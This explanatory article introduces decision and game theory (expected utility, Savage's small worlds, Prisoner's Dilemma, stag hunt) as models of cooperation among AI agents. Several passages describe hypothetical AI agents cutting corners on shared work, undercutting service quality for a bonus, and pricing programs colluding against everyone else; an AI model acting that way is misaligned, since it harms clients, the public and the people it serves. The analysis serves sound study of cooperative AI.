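# Decision theory and game theory as simple models of cooperation among AI agents

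## Decision problems, games and cooperative AI

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Game theory is the study of situations in which several agents choose and the outcome depends on all of their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as examples of agents, and in both fields a piece of software that pursues a goal fits just as well. Theorists in both fields work with very small models, often just a table with two rows and two columns. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that took its name in 2020, use such tables to work out when AI systems that serve different people will cooperate.

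### One agent and an uncertain world

A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and an outcome for each pair of the two. In the best-known version of the theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the states are those features of the world that the agent has no control over and is uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a walk on a day when it may rain. With some numbers added, the problem looks like this:

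| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 (very comfortable stroll) | 0 (miserable wet stroll) |
| Take the umbrella | 7 (comfortable stroll) | 7 (comfortable stroll) |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another. To find them, we set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 10. We then offer the walker a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until she likes the gamble as much as a certain comfortable stroll. If that takes a 70% chance of the best outcome, the stroll has a utility of 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. A 7 for the walker and a 7 for her neighbour need not represent the same amount of satisfaction.

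The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an option $f$ that leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$,

$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If the walker puts the chance of rain at 20%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 7 for taking it, so she should leave it. She should take it if she puts the chance of rain above 30%. At 40%, for example, leaving it has an expected utility of only 6.

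John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave a justification for the rule "choose the option with the highest expected utility". They proved that if an agent can rank all its options from best to worst, and its attitude to gambles meets two further conditions, then there are utilities for which its preferences follow the rule. People break one of those conditions in some well-known choices between lotteries, often without seeming irrational, so the rule describes human beings only roughly.

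### From states to another agent's choices

Rain falls whether or not the walker has an umbrella. *Multiagent Framework*, a chapter of an AI textbook, covers such cases by treating "nature" as a special agent that has no preferences and acts, perhaps at random. If an agent with preferences takes nature's place, the decision problem becomes a game.

Two firms jointly produce market reports for a client, and each gives its half of the work to an AI agent. Firm A's agent gathers the data and firm B's agent analyses them. Each agent can work carefully (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). If both work carefully, the client is satisfied and each agent gets a payoff of 3. If only one cuts corners, it saves effort and gets 4, while the other has to repair the damage and gets 0. If both cut corners, the client pays for a poor report and each agent gets 1.

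| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to A's agent and the second is the payoff to B's. The first numbers alone define an ordinary decision problem for A's agent, with B's choice as the unknown instead of the weather. Adding the second numbers makes it a game, which consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan of action. In chess it would have to cover every position that might come up, but here each agent acts once, so a strategy is just a choice of one action. Payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything the agent cares about. For example, the 4 would be lower if A's agent felt bad about letting its partner down.

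This particular game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, and van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, both use. Suppose A's agent thinks that B's agent will cooperate with probability $q$. Then

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 3q, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = 4q + 1(1-q) = 3q + 1.$$

Defecting comes out ahead by exactly 1, whatever $q$ is. The walker needed a forecast and A's agent does not. Theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating: it gives a higher payoff no matter what the other player does. (The calculation uses the same $q$ on both sides, and so takes for granted that A's choice has no bearing on what A should expect of B. That is reasonable for two strangers, but not for two copies of one program, which would tend to make the same choice.)

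A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In a small table, one can find the equilibria by checking each cell. At 3, 3, either agent gains by defecting. At 0, 4 or 4, 0, the exploited agent also gains by defecting, because its payoff rises from 0 to 1. At 1, 1, an agent that switches alone drops to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

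Players can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which gives each available action a probability. Randomising doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that tosses a coin gets an average of 3.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while an agent that defects gets 4 and 1. But some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable can be beaten, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal odds. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

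Van Damme sets out two of John Nash's reasons for expecting players to play an equilibrium. First, if there were a single correct theory of rational play and all the players knew it, following it would have to produce an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player could do better by ignoring it. Second, players repeatedly drawn from large populations may learn from experience which actions work best, and if their behaviour settles, it will be at an equilibrium. The first argument runs into difficulty when a game has several equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, which is part of why it is such a popular example.

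Mutual defection is a bad outcome, since moving to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Such a move is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. We can call it an improvement without comparing A's utilities with B's. Games like this, in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would, are called social dilemmas.

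### What cooperative AI studies

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed the name "cooperative AI" and defined it narrowly as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a technically precise scope because they feared that the term would otherwise blur into "beneficial AI" or "trustworthy AI". They also listed four capabilities for researchers to work on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments to them, and building institutions. Commitment would help, for example, when a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes in heavy traffic. Another car would make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on and not staying in the second car's lane.

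The field is mainly concerned with *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. These games fall between those in which all agents share the same utility function and those in which one agent can win only if another loses. *Multiagent Framework* places most interactions in this middle range, and gives the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean street but also want each other's customers. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, also finds that most realistic settings are mixed. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game because both agents prefer payoffs of 3, 3 to 1, 1 but rank 4, 0 and 0, 4 in opposite orders.

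In an interview with Daniel Filan, Caspar Oesterheld described the most central case as one in which two parties, such as companies or governments, each build an AI system, and the systems then interact in a mixed-motive setting. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a version with more agents, in which agents from different providers buy services from one another and negotiate agreements on a shared platform. The platform's designer may have little control over the agents' goals.

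People don't always want more cooperation. Two pricing programs that cooperate to keep prices high, for example, are a problem for everyone else. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting that depends on competition. The market-report agents are a case of conflict, even though neither is trying to harm the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?* gives the field two aims, reducing such risks and using advanced AI to help people cooperate with each other.

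### Why begin with game theory

Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that cooperation between machines can be studied by observing how people cooperate or by running experiments on AI systems. But they argue that game theory should provide the theoretical foundations, since it already has a language for situations in which several agents each pursue their own objectives. One could object that careful engineering should make the subject unnecessary. If developers align every AI system, that is, make its objectives match human values, it is unclear what dilemmas the systems would still face.

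Their answer is the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents together provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humanity cares only about the quality of the whole. Each agent cares about that too, but it also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one of them drops to 6, the service gets worse by 1 but that agent's bonus goes up by 2, so it gets 10. Undercutting a tie by one level gains 1 in the same way at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Any two neighbouring levels form a Prisoner's Dilemma. With only levels 1 and 0 available, for example, each agent gets 3 if both choose 1 and 2 if both choose 0. If they choose differently, the agent that chooses 0 gets 4 and the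 other gets 0.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels brings the alignment as close to perfect as one likes, which addresses the objection that a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 may be too large for near-perfect alignment. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same bonus is very small, but the undercutting still continues to the bottom of the scale. The argument is weaker on whether real agents would undercut each other that far. Van Damme reports that human players tend to carry out only a few rounds of this kind of reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect less restraint from machines, because typical learning algorithms based only on the learner's own payoff would converge on the bad equilibrium.

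The conclusion also does not depend on humans sharing an objective. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user or owner does not prevent conflict if the users or owners have diverging interests. Oesterheld told Filan that even a very capable agent can end up in a bad equilibrium, since each player in it is already responding as well as it can to the others. Training that makes agents better at responding to their surroundings could therefore leave them in the same bad equilibrium.

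### Cooperative AI, noncooperative games

Game theorists divide games into "cooperative" and "noncooperative" ones, and most work on cooperative AI uses the noncooperative kind. Van Damme calls these terms misleading. Players in both kinds of game want the same sorts of things, but the rules allow them to do different things. In cooperative games, players may negotiate, form coalitions and perhaps make side payments, and an outside mechanism, which Nash pictured as an umpire, enforces their agreements at no cost. Noncooperative games have no umpire, so a promise binds a player only if the rules include a way to make it binding. Any other agreement must be one that the players will keep out of self-interest.

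In the market reports example, cooperative theory would assume that the two agents can sign a contract for careful work, and would then be used to analyze how they divide the gains. This assumes the cooperation that researchers in cooperative AI most want to explain. Noncooperative theory can still describe contracts, as extra moves with their own payoffs. Nash thought it was the more fundamental theory because it should always be possible to write the bargaining into the game. However, van Damme notes that a model with all the bargaining written in may be too complicated to learn anything from.

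Filan put a layman's version of the complaint to Oesterheld, that people facing a Prisoner's Dilemma would often just talk it out or set up some way to enforce a deal. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but said that a way to enforce deals usually creates many equilibria, some better for one side and some for the other, and the players have to settle on one. The fair deal is obvious in a symmetric game like the one above, but may not be in an asymmetric one.

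### What a small table leaves open

Whoever drew up the table of market reports left out nearly everything. It assumes that the two agents have never met and will never meet again, that the client cannot complain, that no third firm is waiting to take over the work, and that neither agent can read the other's code. Some of these omissions reverse the answer while others make no difference, and we cannot tell which from the table alone. Savage called such a simplified description a "small world". Decision theory and game theory both face the question of how far conclusions about a small world hold for the larger world it simplifies, and the question arises even for the walker with the umbrella. Researchers still dispute the answer for AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued at a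 summer school in August 2026 that researchers need to move beyond models of perfectly rational, adversarial agents, and to allow for mixed motives and for agents that adapt to and model one another.

A decision problem becomes a game when the outcome also depends on the choices of other agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Unlike the rock, the person may try to guess what is coming. In its longer example, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one has a 10% risk of falling rocks, and one has a 20% risk of cobras. This is an easy decision problem, but it becomes a game if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting at one of the bridges on the far side. The safe bridge is the obvious place to wait, so the fugitive has a reason to prefer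 the rocky one, but the pursuer can work that out too. The fugitive can estimate the danger from the rocks by watching the cliff, but the pursuer can follow and exploit any argument for expecting them at a particular bridge. This difficulty doesn't appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. In most games the players have no dominant strategy, so they need some basis for their beliefs about one another.

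## How a small model stands in for a complex world

The walker with the umbrella considered only two states, rain and no rain. A real afternoon can go in countless ways. It may drizzle for five minutes, or a passing bus may soak her on a dry street. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage called the short list of states a small world and the full list the grand world, and described how the two relate.

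### From detailed states to coarse ones

Savage starts with a set of states, each detailed enough to determine the consequence of every available act. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a horse race. The states are the possible winners, an act is a bet, and a consequence is a payout. Formally, an act is a function from states to consequences. A bet on horse A is the function that gives $100 if A wins and nothing if B or C wins. The bettor doesn't need to know what makes one horse faster than another. The race may even be over, as long as she hasn't heard the result.

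A person's choices between bets reveal her probabilities. If she would rather have $100 if A wins than $100 if B wins, she thinks A is more likely to win. Before Savage, Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from bets by assuming that people value money in proportion to its amount, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities by assuming known probabilities. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together. He proved that a person whose preferences over acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

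The most disputed axiom is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the bettor prefers $100 on A to $100 on B, and the bookmaker then offers to pay her $100 if C wins, whichever bet she takes. She should still prefer the bet on A, because both bets pay the same if C wins.

To build a small world, we sort the detailed states into groups and treat each group as one coarse state. "No rain" is such a group, and it includes the afternoon with the bus. For each act, we now specify only one consequence per group, but that consequence is no longer final. On "a very comfortable stroll", the walker might meet a friend or twist her ankle, depending on which detailed state in the group is the true one. So each small-world consequence is an uncertain prospect in the grand world, and its utility has to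 summarise everything that might follow from it.

Savage's theory also requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state, which is hard to guarantee when the consequence is a summary of this kind. A comfortable stroll may be worth more on a dry day, when other people are out. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later said he had been aware of such difficulties when he wrote about small worlds.

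The probabilities of the states must also not depend on the act. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) spells out that neither the menu of options nor the option chosen may alter the state of the world. Suppose a delivery firm can pay 1 for a lock on its parcel box. A table with the states "parcel stolen" and "parcel not stolen" would break this condition, because the lock changes the chance of theft. It would also lead to the absurd conclusion that the firm should never buy the lock, since in each state the firm is better off by 1 without it. A better table would use states that the firm can't influence, such as "a thief tries the box" and "no thief tries the box", and include the effect of the lock in the consequences.

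### A delivery with two states or three

A software agent that dispatches parcels has two options. With option A, its van takes the parcel halfway and a partner firm's courier takes it the rest of the way. With option B, its own van makes the whole trip, which is slower but always works. The agent distinguishes normal days from days when traffic is disrupted.

| | Normal (0.9) | Disrupted (0.1) | Expected utility |
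|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Option B | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Option A wins by 9 to 8. But on some normal days the partner's courier turns up late, and then A pays only 4. If we split the normal days accordingly, the table looks like this:

| | Normal, partner reliable (0.6) | Normal, partner unreliable (0.3) | Disrupted (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.2 |
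| Option B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Now B has the higher expected utility, although the roads and the partner haven't changed. The first table was wrong to use 10 as A's payoff for every normal day, because A's payoff is 10 only when the partner is reliable. The partner is reliable on two thirds of normal days, so A's average payoff on a normal day is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 4 = 8. With 8 in place of 10, the two-state table gives A an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, the same as the three-state table.

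In general, if we merge a group of states $N$, the two calculations agree only if the payoff we enter for the group is the conditional average

$$\bar u(f,N)=\sum_{s\in N}P(s\mid N)\,u(f(s)).$$

Multiplying this by $P(N)$ gives back exactly the terms that we merged. (A payoff that is slightly wrong can still lead to the right choice. Here any figure below about 8.9 would favour B.)

The method works because expected utility is a weighted sum. It can fail for theories that let a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, one such rule multiplies each step up in utility by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. Under this rule, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth (⅔)² + (⅓)² = 5/9, and an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth ¼. But if we first replace both lower outcomes in the gamble with ¼, the whole gamble is worth only 4/9. An agent that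 follows such a rule would have to work with the most detailed description it can get.

Calculating the conditional average of 8 required details that the coarse table leaves out. An agent that maximises expected utility could instead estimate the average from a log of past deliveries, without knowing why some normal days go badly. But the estimate is accurate only while the partner stays reliable on two thirds of normal days. If that share rose above about 81%, A would become the better option.

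The share may also change for a reason unrelated to traffic. The partner's courier may be working for another agent, which decides each day whether to be on time. According to *Philosophy of Game Theory*, a rational agent in this situation should ask what the others will do, given their beliefs about what the agent itself will do, and how to respond, rather than what to do given what is likely to happen.

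### Why Savage kept to small worlds

Savage thought people could make only some decisions in this way. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, recalls the two proverbs Savage used to distinguish them. In a small world, one can always "look before you leap", but in what Binmore calls a large world, there are some bridges that one can't cross before coming to them. Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life in light of everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore proposed to attack simple problems by confining attention to a world small enough to survey. He had no general rule for choosing such a world and thought it took judgement and experience.

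In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) give an example of each kind of problem. A manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible for a 12-ounce soup can may find the best shape with solid geometry, and can be sure that no other design uses less. A manufacturer designing an aircraft's flight control system can't be sure that its design is the best, because nobody can list all the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

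Even in a small world, a person's first judgements may not fit together. Savage learned this from the French economist Maurice Allais, who gave him two choices at a conference in Paris in 1952. In a common version, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people, like Savage, take the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Imagining a lottery with 100 tickets helps to show why these choices don't fit together.

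| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so by the sure-thing principle that column should not matter. Without it, the two choices are identical. In *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) repeat the story that Allais asked Savage how he could expect other people to satisfy his axioms if he didn't satisfy them himself. Savage replied the next day that the axioms had helped him find and correct a mistake.

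Binmore thinks that Savage meant people to arrive at their probabilities in the same way. A person asks what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive, then adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Suppose the delivery firm's manager thinks that 90% of days are normal. The traffic forecast is good on half of all days. Asked separately, she says that 95% of days with a good forecast and 70% of days with a bad one are normal. These two figures average 82.5%, so at least one of her three judgements has to change. Which one she changes depends on how much she trusts each. Once her judgements are consistent, they all follow from a single set of starting probabilities, her *prior*. She can update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but by then the rule is only a convenient way to keep track of conclusions she has already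 reached.

Many Bayesians, who hold that rational beliefs are always probabilities revised by Bayes' rule, work in the opposite direction, starting with a prior and calculating everything else from it. Binmore's main objection is that this makes beliefs consistent but no more accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky can place consistent bets and still be wrong about the wheel. Likewise, the delivery agent that uses the two-state table violates none of Savage's axioms, yet it loses an average of 0.8 per delivery by choosing A. Binmore adds that physicists continue to use both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Physicists would like a consistent theory but would not give up accuracy to get one.

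Under suitable conditions, beliefs updated by Bayes' rule converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. When the list of possible states is finite, the proof assumes that the list includes the true state and that the prior gives it a nonzero probability. A delivery agent that has never considered whether its partner is reliable could collect traffic reports for years without finding out.

### What the agent may not know

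Savage's table requires definite probabilities, definite consequences and a complete list of states. In *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, Drechsler (2012) distinguishes the cases in which an agent lacks each of these.

Decision theorists use the term *ambiguity* for cases where an agent can't settle on a single set of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's standard example is an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. For the same prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Many would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. One popular response is to let the agent keep several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the lowest expected utility that any of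 them gives. Suppose the delivery agent knows only that its partner is reliable on somewhere between 50% and 90% of normal days. Then A's expected utility lies between 6.3 and 8.46, so an agent following this rule chooses B, which gives 8 for certain.

Under *option uncertainty*, the agent can list the states but doesn't know what an option would lead to in each of them. For example, it may know that the partner is sometimes late but not how much a late parcel will cost. We can try to turn this into ordinary uncertainty by splitting "partner unreliable" into a state with a high penalty and one with a low penalty, but the agent then needs probabilities for the new states and may have nothing to base them on. Drechsler also shows how option uncertainty can explain why people tend to stay with what they have. People who dislike this sort of uncertainty will often prefer the status quo if it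 is the only option whose consequences they know.

The hardest case is *state space uncertainty*, in which something may happen that isn't on the list of states. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the state space as a list of "known unknowns" and accepts that decision theory does not try to deal with possibilities that nobody has listed. Models of ambiguity help little here because, according to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), they still begin with a set of states like Savage's and change only the treatment of probabilities. Models of unawareness begin instead with the states that the agent has in mind.

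The agent may suspect that its list is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that if the agent knew which possibilities were missing, it could add them and give them a little probability. Even if it can't describe them, it can still estimate how likely it is to meet evidence it can't explain, and how good or bad that would be for it. The delivery agent might set aside 5% probability for "something else" and guess that A would do badly in that case. This may well be sensible, but the guess is based on how surprises usually turn out rather than on states the agent has examined.

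Binmore proposes that after a surprise, an agent should keep its probabilities for the old events and give each new event a range of probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that has a probability only for red knows that the probability of white is between 0 and ⅔. Binmore then evaluates gambles using a kind of average of the two ends of the range, which is quite different from expected utility.

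### How Bayesians reply

Bayesians begin their answer to these worries with the axioms. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) says that anyone who accepts them ought to act as if she held a single well-defined belief, whatever her philosophical views. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore demanded that critics name the axiom they reject. His demand is reasonable when the dispute is about ambiguity, because people who bet on Ellsberg's urn in the usual way violate the sure-thing principle, and we can ask them whether they want to change their bets.

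This argument is less effective against Binmore, who accepts the axioms in a small world. He objects that they assume, without saying so, that the agent has already thought through its list of states. He compares them to Euclid's axioms, which imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. That is accurate enough for a triangle drawn in a field but wrong for one drawn across an ocean. Checking the proof, however carefully, won't show a surveyor at what size the result becomes too inaccurate to use.

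Bayesians may also reply that the agent can use a different small world for each problem. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with “Small Worlds”* develops such a theory, in which the agent builds a set of states from the events that seem relevant to the act it is considering. Under axioms similar in spirit to Savage's, the agent still maximises expected utility. This is close to what people do, but it assumes that they can take their problems one at a time. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, a paper in *Management Science*, shows that treating problems separately is not always safe.

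That paper shows that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility within one small world only if its gambles are probabilistically independent of the gambles in the others. Suppose the delivery agent sends two parcels on a normal day, and the client will cancel the contract if both arrive late. If the agent uses two unrelated partners, and each runs late on one day in three, the chance of losing the contract that day is one in nine. If it uses one such partner for both parcels, the chance is one in three. An agent that considers each parcel separately would miss this difference.

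### What a simple model is for

Binmore regards Bayesian decision theory as a modelling tool that is arguably at least as good as any other, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to make every decision. He also does not object to its use in game theory, because a game is almost by definition a small world, where nothing outside the rules can surprise the players.

That is true of the table, but two real firms may be playing a different game. Gilboa and colleagues describe a classical view of game theory on which the game must describe the real situation in full, including any ability the players have to commit themselves and any chance that they will meet again. The market-report table falls far short of that standard, as do nearly all the tables theorists use, so its usefulness must come from something other than completeness.

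Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a model by its predictions, and need not worry about false assumptions about individuals as long as their conclusions about markets are fairly accurate. Some simple models predict badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If the players care only about money, the second should accept any positive amount, so the first should offer almost nothing. Experiments since 1982 have often contradicted this prediction. Anyone who treated the model as a general rule would have to limit where it applies or add other motives to the payoffs.

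A modeller can also aim for an approximation, with a limit on how much the omissions could matter. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) derives such a limit for an agent that may not have observed everyone who could act. Suppose option $x$ beats option $y$ by $m$ in the cases that the model covers, and $y$ never beats $x$ by more than $L$ in the cases that it leaves out. If the omitted cases have probability $w$, the expected advantage of $x$ is at least $(1-w)m - wL$, so $x$ is sure to remain at least as good as long as

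$$w \le \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

In the two-state delivery table, A's advantage is 1. If A never pays less than 0 and B always pays 8, then $L$ is 8, and the choice of A is safe if the omitted cases have a probability of at most 1/9, or about 11%. Days with an unreliable partner had a probability of 30%. The agent can calculate the limit without knowing what it has left out, but it does have to know how bad the omitted cases could be, and for events that it has never imagined it may not. (In larger games, errors in the estimated payoffs need a similar allowance.)

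Adding detail to a table can also make an act more complex to describe. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) measures an act's complexity by how many groups the states must be divided into to describe it. B needs only one group, while A needs two in the first delivery table and three in the second. *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the expected-utility picture of AI agents. Real agents have limited computing power, so a coarse table may be the best they can manage.

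In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2013), Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues suggest that economists often use a model as a case to compare with other cases. Their main example is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers can't judge quality and trade can collapse completely. Akerlof worked out what would happen in an imaginary market, without new data on car sales, and economists now ask how closely real markets resemble it. On this view, the ultimatum game experiments don't refute the game-theoretic model of that game. The experiments and the model are both cases, and someone predicting how people would divide millions of dollars must judge which is more similar to that situation.

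Simple models are also easier to match to real problems. Applying a model means matching its parts to parts of the problem. A model with 3 parts can be matched to a problem with 10 in 720 ways, and a model with 10 parts in more than 3.6 million. In Michael Spence's model, workers use education to signal their ability to employers. A student who knows this model may see why a lawyer new in town would sign a five-year lease when a six-month one costs the same per month. Clients may infer that only a good lawyer could afford the commitment. A more realistic model of education, with scholarships and different kinds of college, would make the resemblance much harder to spot.

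The drawback of this flexibility is that the model can't be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that without a rule for judging similarity, a theorist has not made a testable prediction. Someone designing a platform for AI agents needs at least a testable prediction of whether the agents will cooperate, and will have to supply the similarity rule or run the test.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein goes further in giving up prediction. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) treats game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict. On this view, a good model includes the factors that the decision-makers perceive as relevant, even if these differ from the physical rules. If the delivery agent has never thought about its partner's reliability, the two-state table is the right model of its reasoning but a poor guide to what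 it will earn. Anyone modelling AI agents has to decide whether they want to describe the agents' reasoning or predict their results.

Rubinstein's more recent view is that a model is simply a story. *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (Rubinstein, 2026) adapts a tale by Chekhov in which an employer has 17 pretexts for cutting a governess's pay by a rouble. She can accept each cut or quit, and quitting would cost her 8.5 roubles and him 100. Reasoning backwards from the last pretext, the employer calculates that she will accept exactly eight cuts, but she refuses the first and leaves with a suitcase she has already packed. For Rubinstein, a model can be interesting or dull, realistic or unrealistic, but not right or wrong, and it needs neither predictive power nor testing.

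In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) described expected utility as an argument by analogy, which compares one's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. The comparison the delivery agent makes determines what it needs to learn. If the partner's lateness is like rain, the agent needs a better estimate of how often it happens, but if it is like cutting corners on a market report, the agent needs to know what the partner gains by being late.

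## What changes when the world contains another decision-maker

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought "interactive decision theory" would be a better name for game theory. In *Game and Economic Theory*, a volume in his honour, Hart and Neyman (1995) explain that a lone agent that can rank outcomes usually faces a well-defined optimisation problem. When there are several agents, they note, ranking the outcomes is no longer enough to rank the decisions, because the outcome also depends on what the others decide. If Aumann's name is accurate, the rule from decision theory should still apply, and a player should estimate how likely each of the other player's actions is and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

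### A forecast of the other player

In the market-report game this is easy, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the forecast is. The forecast does matter in the *stag hunt*. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag or a hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag requires both of them.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

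A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability $p$ compares

$$EU(\text{stag}) = 4p, \qquad EU(\text{hare}) = 3.$$

Going for the stag is right only if $p$ is at least ¾. At 70%, the stag yields 2.8 on average, so she should take the hare, even though both hunters would be better off if both went for the stag. The game has two equilibria without randomising: both hunters go for the stag, or both take hares. In a third equilibrium, each goes for the stag with probability ¾, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare.

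So expected utility settles the hunter's choice once she has a value for $p$. The walker with the umbrella could get her probability of rain from the sky or from old weather records. The hunter may have records of what her partner did before, but if he chooses in the same way as she does, they are not enough, because his choice depends on what he expects her to do.

He will go for the stag only if he thinks it at least ¾ likely that she will. Her $p$ is therefore the probability that his forecast of her is ¾ or more. By the same reasoning, his forecast is the probability that her forecast of him is ¾ or more, but her forecast of him is $p$, the number she was trying to work out. Learning more about stags doesn't help. She can consistently believe that he expects her to hunt stag because he expects her to expect the same of him, and so on, but she can just as consistently believe this about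 hares.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, objects to the usual argument for Nash equilibrium. One player will play her part only if she believes the other will play his, and the only justification for his playing it is his belief that she will play hers. Aumann calls this argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", even for games with a single equilibrium. The preface of the *Handbook of Game Theory* goes further, arguing that "optimal decision" has a clear meaning for one person, who only has to find it, but not for several people, since in general none of them controls the outcome.

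### Is any coherent belief good enough?

One response is that the hunter has no special problem. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied to games the modern subjective view of probability, on which a person can have a probability for anything she is unsure of, including another player's move. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, summarises their advice that players should maximise expected utility given their own probabilities for what the others will do, using all the evidence they have about how the others behave. Players who do this need not end up in a Nash equilibrium or any other game-theoretic solution.

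Kadane and Larkey thought several of game theory's standard distinctions were unimportant, such as whether a game has two players or more and whether one player's gain is another's loss. They gave more weight to whether the players meet once or repeatedly, which makes sense if past behaviour is the main evidence about future behaviour.

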